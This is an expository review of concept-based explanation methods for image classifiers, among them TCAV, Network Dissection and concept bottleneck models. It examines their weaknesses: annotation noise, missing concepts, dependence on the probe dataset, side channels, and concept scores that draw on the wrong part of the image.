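# Concept-based explanations of vision models: the limits of predefined, annotated concepts and the methods that discover concepts instead

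## How concept-based explanations work and what they need from annotators

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed set. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as the Boeing 737 and the Boeing 747, and it classified 92.2% of the test photographs correctly. The photographs came from a dataset of 10,000 introduced in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (2013). High accuracy doesn't show which visual cues the classifier uses. Some families differ only in small structural details, and the classifier may have learned those. It may also have learned an airline's paint scheme, if that airline flies mostly one family, and would then fail on a repainted aircraft.

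The usual first tool for explaining a vision model's prediction is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the score for the predicted class depends on it. The map shows where in the picture the evidence lies. But if the bright patch covers an aeroplane's wing, the cue could be the wing's shape, the engine hanging from it or a painted stripe. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a gap between "where" and "what". Concept-based explanations try to supply the "what" by describing a model in terms of concepts, which are properties of images that a person could recognise and name, such as a part, a colour, a texture or an object.

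People can find heat maps hard to read even when there are only two cues to choose between. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate which cue each network relied on. They also showed heat maps to 50 crowdworkers and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. The workers ranked the right cue higher 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right. The study covered only two heat-map techniques, so its results may not apply to others.

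Most later work follows the pattern of the three methods below. Two examine a network after training, and the other builds the concepts into the model. All three work with the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it turns pixels into class scores.

### TCAV

Kim and colleagues named their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The analyst picks a class (such as zebra), a layer of the network and a concept (such as striped), then supplies two sets of pictures, one of striped things and one chosen at random. Labelled pictures used to explain a model this way are called a probe dataset, and they are usually not part of the model's training data. TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the concept raises the model's score for the class across images of that class.

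The analyst runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The separation is rarely perfect; Nicolson and colleagues give 80 to 95% as the typical accuracy. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written *v*.

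Next comes the link to the class. For each zebra picture the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra score, that is, how fast the score rises as each activation rises. The product of the gradient with the CAV is the sensitivity of that picture to the concept:

S = gradient · v

For example, if a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and a picture's gradient is (1, −0.5), then S = 1 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2. S is positive, so a small step in the "striped" direction raises the picture's zebra score, by about 0.002 for a step of length 0.01.

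The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is above zero, so the magnitude of S doesn't affect it. If a class had three pictures with sensitivities of 0.2, 0.05 and −0.5, its score would be two thirds, although the average sensitivity is negative. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes as well. The score also depends on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues point out that if no non-linear step follows the layer, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

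The vectors also need a statistical test, because any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a boundary and hence a vector. Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with those of random vectors, which come from separating one random set from another. The random vectors' scores usually average close to 0.5, so a score well above that indicates that the concept raises the class score, and a score well below it indicates that the concept lowers the class score. In one widely used network, the test rejected vectors for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras. The test screens out vectors with no stable relation to the class, but a vector that passes may still stand for something other than, or in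 addition to, the word on its label.

Heat maps had failed on the captioned pictures, but TCAV scores closely followed the cue that each network relied on. TCAV can also work with few examples. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This fits earlier evidence that a network's internal image of a dumbbell included the arm holding it.

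### Network Dissection

TCAV needs an analyst with a hypothesis, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looks for a concept that matches each unit in a network. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, and for every image it produces a coarse grid of activations, one for each position in the image. The method takes the network and a large set of images whose pixels are labelled with concepts, and it returns the best-matching concept for each unit, with a score.

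For each unit, the procedure finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counted over all positions in all pictures. It enlarges the unit's coarse activation grid to the size of the picture and keeps the region above the threshold. It then compares this region with the mask for a concept, such as the pixels that belong to wheels, by computing the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Both numbers are totals over all pictures in the dataset that have labels of the relevant kind. The unit counts as a detector for the concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU.

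That cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels in total, wheels cover 40,000, and the two overlap on 2,500. The union is 47,500 pixels and the IoU is about 0.053, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though three quarters of its area lies outside the wheels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors they find but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is better evidence for comparisons between networks than for the name of any one unit. When people judged the names for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, they accepted 71% of the automatic names as descriptive, compared with 91% of names written by humans.

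When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of that layer, which preserves the information in them, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Interpretable directions are thus not everywhere in the space, and many of them coincide with single units, which makes those units a sensible place to look for concepts. But the overlap score is computed without any class score, so it can show that a unit responds where wheels are, but not whether the classifier uses that unit to label a bus.

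### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the problem of reading concepts out of a finished network by training a model that has to go through them. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g takes the image x and returns a list of concept scores, such as "bone spur present". The label predictor f takes this list, and nothing else, and returns the label:

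prediction = f(g(x))

There are three ways to train the pair. In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict them. In the sequential scheme, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. The joint scheme trains both at once and minimises the label error plus the concept error weighted by λ. Joint training lets the label error change the concept scores. This can cause leakage, in which a score carries more information than the true concept label.

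Koh and colleagues tested the design on bird photographs and knee x-rays. On the birds, the joint CBM was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, naming the wrong species in 19.9% of cases rather than 17.5%. The independent and sequential CBMs were noticeably less accurate, with error rates of about 24%. The CBMs' concept scores were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for linear classifiers fitted afterwards to an ordinary network's activations, much as in TCAV.

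Although the model loses some accuracy, its user can correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored an image artefact as a bone spur, she can change that score, and f computes a new prediction from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. In the x-ray task, where the model grades the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depends on how the model is trained. In a joint model with a very small λ, using the true concepts made the grades slightly less accurate, because f had learned to use scores that no longer matched their names.

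### What the annotators supply

The three methods need different kinds and amounts of annotation. TCAV needs the least, with a few dozen example images per concept. These need not come from the model's training data, and someone without machine-learning expertise can collect them. Network Dissection needs pixel-level outlines of concepts, but one annotated dataset works for any convolutional network. For a CBM, someone has to label every training image for every concept on the list, though not where the concept appears in the image, and repeat the work for each new task. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, see this labelling effort as the main limit on using such models at scale. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 100 works on CBMs in *What's in the Bottle?*, add that the fully annotated datasets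 that early work assumed rarely exist in practice.

Bau and colleagues assembled the pixel labels for Network Dissection by merging five existing collections into Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It covers objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. An illustration in their paper gives its size as 1,197 segmentation tasks for each unit, but the table of categories adds up to 1,376 concepts, including 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts. Broden includes only concepts with at least ten pictures. Most labels are pixel masks, but textures and scenes apply to whole pictures, so Broden doesn't record where the stripes are in a picture labelled "striped". A program assigned the colour labels. Researchers also use Broden for TCAV. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, took most of their example sets for natural images from it.

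The standard dataset for CBMs is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape, for a total of nearly 3.7 million labels. A single crowdworker with no training in birds provided each label, and some of the options are similar, so one worker might call a belly red where another would choose "rufous", a reddish brown.

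To deal with the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If the workers marked more than half of the crows in the data as having black wings, every crow receives the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Later work, such as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), uses the same vote and filter. The paper's reasons are that the original labels are too noisy and that voting improves performance, but it acknowledges that voting can harm fairness in some cases. The knee x-ray labels did not go through this process. Radiologists assessed each image individually, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

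The vote gives every photograph of a species the same 112 attribute labels, whatever the photograph shows, and this matters for almost every result on CUB. A crow photographed from the front with its wings out of view is still labelled as having black wings. A female whose plumage differs from the male's is labelled with the male's colours if most of the pictures show males. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model can therefore reach perfect concept accuracy without examining wings or beaks, by recognising the species in any way it can and outputting that species' labels.

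Koh and colleagues thought the approximation "mostly true for this dataset", with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences of sex and age. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on only 84% of the pairs for which the worker was fully certain. The 3% concept error of the original CBMs therefore looks less like success at recognising attributes, since a model that reported only what each photograph shows should disagree with the voted labels far more often. Part of the disagreement between annotations and voted labels must come from workers who were wrong, sometimes confidently, where the vote was right. But worker error does not explain how a model could give the correct leg colour for a photograph that doesn't show the legs.

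The vote also makes the attributes more informative about the species. After the vote, each species has its own row of 112 values, which identifies it with certainty. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs, without the images, the best one named the species correctly in 37.5% of cases.

### Three assumptions

All three methods explain a model in a vocabulary prepared beforehand, and they assume that this vocabulary includes the cue the model uses. Knab and colleagues state the requirement formally for CBMs, saying that the image should hold no further information about the label once the concepts are given. For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit which matches a perfectly recognisable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Few people listing concepts for aircraft would think of the fairings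 that cover the flap mechanism under a wing, yet a classifier could well use them. The filter on CUB makes the problem worse because it removes any attribute found in fewer than ten species, and an attribute that only one or two species have is just the sort of cue that would help identify them.

A label such as "red wing" is also supposed to link the concept to the wing. In Broden, pixel masks show where objects and parts are, but TCAV example sets and CBM labels record only that a concept is present somewhere in the image. Sinha and Zhang note that CBM training does not tie a concept score to the matching region, so the score for "red wing" may come from the head or the background if these predict the label equally well.

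Lastly, the methods assume that concepts vary separately, so that a vector or score can represent one concept alone. Nicolson and colleagues point out that naming a CAV "striped" assumes the word fully describes the vector, which may also encode "red". For the classifier to tell the two apart, the probe dataset needs striped things that are not red and red things that are not striped. After the vote, CUB has little variation of this kind. Its 112 yes-or-no attributes could in principle form about 5 × 10³³ combinations, but the labels contain only 200, one for each species.

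## Concepts missing from the list

A concept-based method scores only the concepts on its list, so it cannot report a cue that the list omits. If a listed concept tends to appear in the same pictures as the omitted cue, it will correlate with the model's predictions, and the method may wrongly identify it as the reason for them.

Suppose a scene classifier answers "airport" whenever a picture contains a runway and ignores everything else. The list has "aeroplane" but not "runway". Of 100 pictures, 50 show a runway. An aeroplane appears in 45 of these and in 5 of the others. The explanation "airport if there is an aeroplane" then agrees with the classifier on 90 of the 100 pictures, yet painting out every aeroplane would not change any predictions. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the 90% agreement, and would have to edit the pictures or think of adding "runway" to the list.

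### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created this situation on purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took x-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the cue. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

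When the planted cue was among the concepts tested, TCAV could show that a network relied on the tag or the stripes, but it had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur. The researchers then left the cue out and compared the two kinds of network on the ordinary concepts. A statistical test found no difference between their TCAV scores for any of the three cues. An engineer who tested only clinical concepts would therefore see much the same explanation for a sound network and for one that relies on the hospital tag. The test result doesn't prove that there is no difference, especially if the list of concepts is short. TCAV was less likely than heat maps to indicate a planted cue that the network did not use.

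Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned about possible spurious cues. Those who were warned and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating of 2, and no other group rejected it. Without the warning, TCAV users gave it a 3, while people who saw only the model's predictions gave it a 4. The explanations lowered trust a little even in users who hadn't been warned, but not enough for them to reject the model.

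*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies with another way to measure how well explanations expose an unknown cue, and argues that some types of explanation may be effective at this. The dispute is about whether an unlisted cue detectably changes the rest of an explanation. Even if it does, the user of a concept-based method would learn only that something is odd, because the list doesn't name the cue.

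### One model and two probe datasets

The probe dataset supplies both the list of concepts and the pictures, so changing it can change the explanation even if the model stays the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, first with the 19,733 pictures of ADE20k and then with the 10,103 pictures of Pascal. Both datasets belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

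The simplest method tested uses a linear classifier to predict the network's output from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the ADE20k explanation included grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the Pascal explanation included plaything and road. Concepts missing from Pascal can't fully explain this difference, since "grandstand" appears in the Pascal explanation for car showrooms and so must have been available. For "corn field", the Pascal explanation included "dog" and the ADE20k explanation did not.

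Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 units, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of the units received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They checked whether such units respond to both things, but the name from the other dataset usually scored below the method's cut-off.

For TCAV, they chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the combined pictures and trained one vector per concept on each dataset. They compared each concept's two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was only about 0.08 (the paper gives 0.078 in its text and 0.087 in a figure). "Ceiling" reached 0.267, while "rock" was slightly below zero. Yet the vectors recognised their concepts well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it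 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

Two vectors can thus both qualify as "rock" vectors while pointing in almost unrelated directions. TCAV may then give the same picture a positive sensitivity with one vector and a negative sensitivity with the other. The TCAV scores can still be similar when cosine similarity is low, since the gradients may lie mostly along a component the two vectors share.

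Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different mix of pictures in each dataset. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but acknowledge that this advice is hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels. Their comparison covers a single scene classifier, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

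### Whether the model has learned the concept

A listed concept may still be a poor candidate for an explanation if the network can hardly recognise it. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network detects beds and infers the bedroom from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to predict each concept from the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. They then compared the results with how well scene and bird classifiers recognise their classes.

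They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the concept above the rest. They adjusted the scores to what they would be if every concept and class were equally rare, because common concepts otherwise have an advantage.

| Labels | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

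They also looked at explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into a sum of concept vectors and a leftover. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

The low percentages make the classifiers look worse than they are, because the adjustment is severe. A classifier might find 90% of the pictures with an attribute and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If one picture in 20 has the attribute, about 32% of the flagged pictures are correct. If one in 200 has it, the rate used for CUB, only about 4% are correct. Every attribute on the CUB list belongs to at least ten of the 200 species, so the true rates are well above one in 200. But the adjustment also applies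 to species, so it can't explain the gap between 2.3% and 65.9%.

Part of the gap may come from training. The class scores come from networks trained to predict those classes, while the concept classifiers used activations learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that using activations from a scene network made no significant difference, which weakens this explanation for Broden.

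A bigger problem is that a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. If five independent cues each give the right answer 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A class can therefore be easier to recognise than any of the concepts it depends on. The network may also use a cue that is close to the labelled concept but doesn't match it, such as the shine of porcelain instead of the whole toilet.

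Later results suggest that labels and training matter. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several kinds of CBM on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The models ranked a picture with the concept above one without it in 97 to 99% of cases. These results are compatible with the earlier finding because the measure is more lenient, the networks were trained directly on the concepts, and every picture of a class has the same labels, so recognising the class is enough to predict them.

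Ramaswamy and colleagues call a concept's learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because weak cues can add up. Still, a large weight on a hard-to-learn concept is a good reason to suspect, as they do, that the method has picked up a correlation, and to test the concept by changing it in the image.

### The cost of a longer list

The obvious response to a missing concept is to add more concepts. Network Dissection uses about 1,200, and the standard CBM for birds uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to work with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten pictures, participants marked which concepts were present, saw the resulting scores for four classes, and guessed which class the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

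| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people took more than twice as long as with 8 and missed more of the concepts in the picture. The last column uses the class with the highest score, given the concepts a participant marked. This result hardly changes with the length of the list and is only slightly better than the result for example pictures. That is disappointing for concepts, because the researchers used only pictures for which the true concept labels led to the model's prediction.

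When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The researchers take 32 as an upper limit. The participants had little background in machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. A method can still search through thousands of concepts if it shows the user only a few.

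### Measuring what the list leaves out

If no list can include everything, it helps to know how much is missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score for this purpose:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose a model classifies 90% of pictures correctly, guessing would be correct 10% of the time, and predictions from the concept scores alone are correct 66% of the time. The completeness is (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. The concepts account for 70% of the model's accuracy above chance.

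To calculate the accuracy from concept scores, Yeh and colleagues measure how strongly the activations at each image position point along each concept vector, and set weak matches to zero. They train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores, then feed the result into the remaining layers of the original model. Because those layers stay fixed, this accuracy depends on the model being explained. However, it counts correct answers rather than agreement with the model, so concepts that led to different mistakes could do just as well.

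Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and high TCAV scores for the individual concepts don't guarantee it. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each concept is present or absent with equal probability and the model outputs "yes" if an odd number are present. If the list is missing one concept, even the best possible prediction of the output is no better than chance, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing concept raises it to 1. They measure each concept's contribution by averaging how much it adds to completeness over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. With three concepts, each would contribute one third.

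The score has a serious weakness because the concept scores are calculated from the activations. With enough directions, even meaningless ones, these scores can preserve all the information the classifier needs. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) showed this for CBMs in which both steps are linear. The first step multiplies the list of activations, *f*, by a matrix *A* to get concept scores, and the second multiplies those by a matrix *B* to get class scores. The result, *BAf*, is the same as multiplying *f* by the single matrix *BA*, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier. Such models reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. High accuracy from concept scores therefore doesn't show that the model uses the concepts on the list. Tapli and colleagues add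 a non-linear layer before the concept scores so that the two steps can't be combined into a single matrix.

### Adding an unlabelled remainder

Another way to deal with an incomplete list is to keep it and add a few unnamed features for whatever it misses. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for a trained model. It uses the concept labels that people gave to each picture, which avoids the problem of scores that carry hidden information. It first fits a linear classifier that predicts the model's output from these labels, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. It then holds this classifier fixed and adds a small number of directions from the model's activations to predict what the labels could not. The labels come first because fitting both parts together could ignore them and copy the model from its activations.

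ELUDE was used to explain a scene classifier with 112 labelled concepts from ADE20k. When the model classified pictures as indoor or outdoor, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7% of its answers. The ceiling was 97.7%, reached by a linear classifier with access to all the activations. When the model had to choose among 16 groups of scenes, the labelled concepts matched only 46.2% of its answers, against a ceiling of 78.0%. Adding four unlabelled directions raised the match to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%.

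The 46.2% average covers very uneven results. The labels matched 99% of the model's "home or hotel" answers and none of its answers for seven other groups. ADE20k has many more pictures of homes than most other scenes, so some of the failure may come from too few examples rather than missing concepts. *UFO* (2023), which selects concepts in a similar way, agreed with ELUDE mainly on scenes that are frequent in the probe dataset.

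ELUDE gave a more surprising result for the joint bird CBM that Koh and colleagues released. Although that model is supposed to classify by concepts, the labels matched only 29.4% of its answers, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Adding eight directions raised the match to over 80%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such models are far from fully interpretable. They also point out that the bird model relies on the exact values of its scores, which yes-or-no labels don't capture.

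Noisy labels probably explain part of the result too. The voted CUB labels identify every species, so on most pictures they should have matched the predictions of a model that is right 80% of the time. The low figure suggests that ELUDE used the annotations of individual photographs, which identify the species far less reliably.

The added directions have no names, so someone has to interpret them by looking at the images that activate them most. In the scene model with four directions, one responded to castle-like buildings, and images of people eating were at the low end of another. With only one or two directions, no clear concept appeared, perhaps because each direction had to cover several. For the bird images, some directions matched single species, such as the roadrunner. These directions show which species the labels failed to explain, but not which cue the model uses to recognise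 them. *ELUDE* warns against calling a model interpretable just because its remainder has few directions, since those few may be very important.

CBMs can also have a remainder. The label predictor then receives the concept scores and some extra units, often called a residual or side channel, that have no concept labels. Marcou and colleagues tested this by cutting the CUB list from 112 concepts to 22 and the AwA2 list from 85 to 9. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly.

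| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| CBM with yes-or-no concept predictions | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| CBM with 20 extra units | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier given the true concept labels | 84.9 | 76.2 |

The extra units recover all the accuracy lost on CUB and nearly all of it on AwA2. On AwA2 the model does better than a linear classifier with perfect concept labels, so the units must supply information that such a classifier can't get from the nine concepts.

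But the more a model relies on its extra units, the less a user can change its predictions by correcting its concepts. When Marcou and colleagues' model had 500 extra units and no special training, correcting its concepts left its accuracy on CUB almost unchanged. After they also trained the model to give the right class following a correction, correcting all 22 concepts raised accuracy above 90%. In their design, correcting a concept also shifts the extra units that usually vary with it, though the user still doesn't know what those units represent. For example, if the concept score has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with an extra unit, raising the score by 3 raises the unit's expected value by 3 × 2/4 = 1.5.

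*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses a simpler safeguard. It trains the concept part first, freezes it, and then trains the remainder on what the concept part fails to predict. A user can remove the remainder to see how well the concepts perform alone. When *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested this on datasets where concept corrections had worked poorly, accuracy improved slightly but the corrections worked no better.

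Extra units can also duplicate the named concepts, as *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out, and a model may then bypass the list even where it is adequate. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), models with a side channel did as well as an ordinary network on artificial images whose concepts carried no information about the class. They had apparently learned to give the concepts little weight. This helps accuracy, but it means that such a model's accuracy doesn't show whether its concepts matter.

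Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly measure how much a model relies on its concepts rather than its side channel. They replace the side channel's output with values that don't depend on the picture, and the score is the fraction of predictions that stay the same. In their tests, models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, and adding a penalty for predictions that change made them rely more on the concepts.

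However, a low score doesn't prove the list is incomplete. Debot and Marra describe a class that applies when exactly one of two listed concepts is present. The two concepts determine the class completely, but a linear label predictor can't express the rule, so the model has to use its side channel to get the answer right.

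## Cues confined to a small part of the image

A concept on the predefined list can still mislead if the model predicts it from the wrong part of the image. Image-level labels allow this because training only brings the predictor's scores closer to the labels, so the predictor can use any cue that predicts the label.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training pictures are labelled "red tail", and that the birds in those 100, and no others, have a white stripe above the eye. The tail is out of view in 15 of the 100. A predictor that uses only the tail gets those 15 wrong, while one that uses only the stripe gets all 1,000 right, so training will favour the stripe. CUB's majority vote makes this kind of mistake more likely because it also labels parts that are hidden in a picture.

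### Heat maps for single concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by making heat maps of a CBM's concept scores instead of its class scores. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. None of the heat-map techniques they tried highlighted the leg for "leg colour", and they found no concept that the model had tied to a meaningful part of the picture. This was true of both joint and independent training, so the label error can't be the only cause.

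Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, used a technique that passes a concept's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The resulting maps often highlighted the bird's eye, whatever the concept. They warn that a single map can therefore mislead. A map for "black eye" that highlights the eye looks right on its own, but maps for other concepts often highlight the same patch.

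How concepts are labelled seems to affect which regions a model uses. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), by the same researchers, includes tests on CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays. When each x-ray had its own concept labels, the models used clearly different regions for different concepts, although for several concepts the highlighted pixels lay outside the correct region. When all x-rays of a class shared the same labels, the highlighted pixels looked very similar for all concepts.

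Heat maps are only indirect evidence, since different techniques can produce different maps for the same network. A more direct test is to alter part of the image and see whether the concept score changes.

### Three measures of locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) developed such tests in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present. For "red tail", this would be the pixels of the tail. A predictor respects locality if changes outside the region don't affect its score. A concept that depends on the whole picture can't fail the test, because nothing lies outside its region.

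Their first measure, locality leakage, uses the most damaging change that an adversary could make:

locality leakage = average over concepts of the largest |score(x′) − score(x)|

Here x is the original picture and x′ is any picture with the same pixels in the concept's local region. If repainting only the background can raise a "red tail" score from 0.1 to 0.9, that concept contributes 0.8. Despite its name, this quantity differs from the leakage that joint training can cause.

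Locality intervention uses only real pictures. For each picture and concept, it searches the dataset for another picture with the same true value of the concept and the most different predicted score, then averages these differences over the concepts. If two birds both have red tails but score 0.95 and 0.60, the difference is 0.35. A predictor that gave every red-tailed bird a score of exactly 1 and every other bird 0 would get a perfect result, even if it used only the head. The two pictures may also show different tails, so a difference in score may come from the tail itself.

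Locality masking covers part of the image with a plain patch. Relevant masking is the change in a concept's score when the patch covers that concept's region, and irrelevant masking is the average change when the patch covers another concept's non-overlapping region. If covering the tail lowers a "red tail" score from 0.9 to 0.4, and covering the beak instead lowers it to 0.88, relevant masking is 0.5 and irrelevant masking is 0.02. A predictor that scores each concept from its own region should have high relevant masking and low irrelevant masking.

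### Shapes that give no clue to one another

Raman and colleagues started with artificial pictures that have one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts are "triangle" and "square" at each position. The shapes are independent, so the shape at one position doesn't help predict the shape at another.

Convolutional predictors with three to seven layers all learned to name every shape correctly. To calculate locality leakage, the researchers repeatedly adjusted the pixels outside the local region in the direction that changed the score most. Leakage was at least 0.4 for every predictor and over 0.9 for those with seven layers. It stayed at 1.0 for seven-layer predictors when the researchers held constant either the number of parameters or the area of the image that can influence a single unit, which suggests that depth itself was responsible. But the pattern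 did not hold for fully connected networks. With 15 units per layer, leakage was 0.97 at a depth of one and 0.74 at a depth of three.

Changes to training didn't solve the problem. Stopping earlier reduced both locality leakage and accuracy. Predictors trained for 30 or more passes through the data were perfectly accurate but had locality leakage of at least 0.9. A strong penalty on large weights reduced the leakage to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy. Training on adversarial images still left the leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. Adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts didn't help either.

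The masking results suggest that these predictors rely on the relevant shape. For the seven-layer CBM with a locality leakage of 1.000, covering the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.052. Covering the shape a predictor relies on should change its score by 0.5 on average. If the predictor then outputs 0.5, every score moves by 0.5, and if it outputs a fixed guess of 0 or 1, half the scores move by 1 and half don't move.

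This predictor therefore used mostly the right region on pictures with a patch over one shape, although a purpose-made pattern elsewhere could override that region's effect. Locality leakage measures how far changes to the rest of the picture can move a score, which matters if someone may tamper with the picture, but it is weaker evidence about what the predictor relies on in ordinary use. Because their search could produce unnatural pictures, Raman and colleagues added a penalty for straying far from the original. They still found small changes that gave a locality leakage near 1.

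The experiment also shows why accuracy on ordinary pictures can't establish whether concept scores depend on a concept's surroundings. Raman and colleagues applied two existing measures of whether concept scores carry information about other concepts. By both measures, the scores were clean at every depth, while locality leakage varied widely. Those measures compare the scores with the true labels on unaltered pictures, so they don't capture how the scores respond when the surroundings change.

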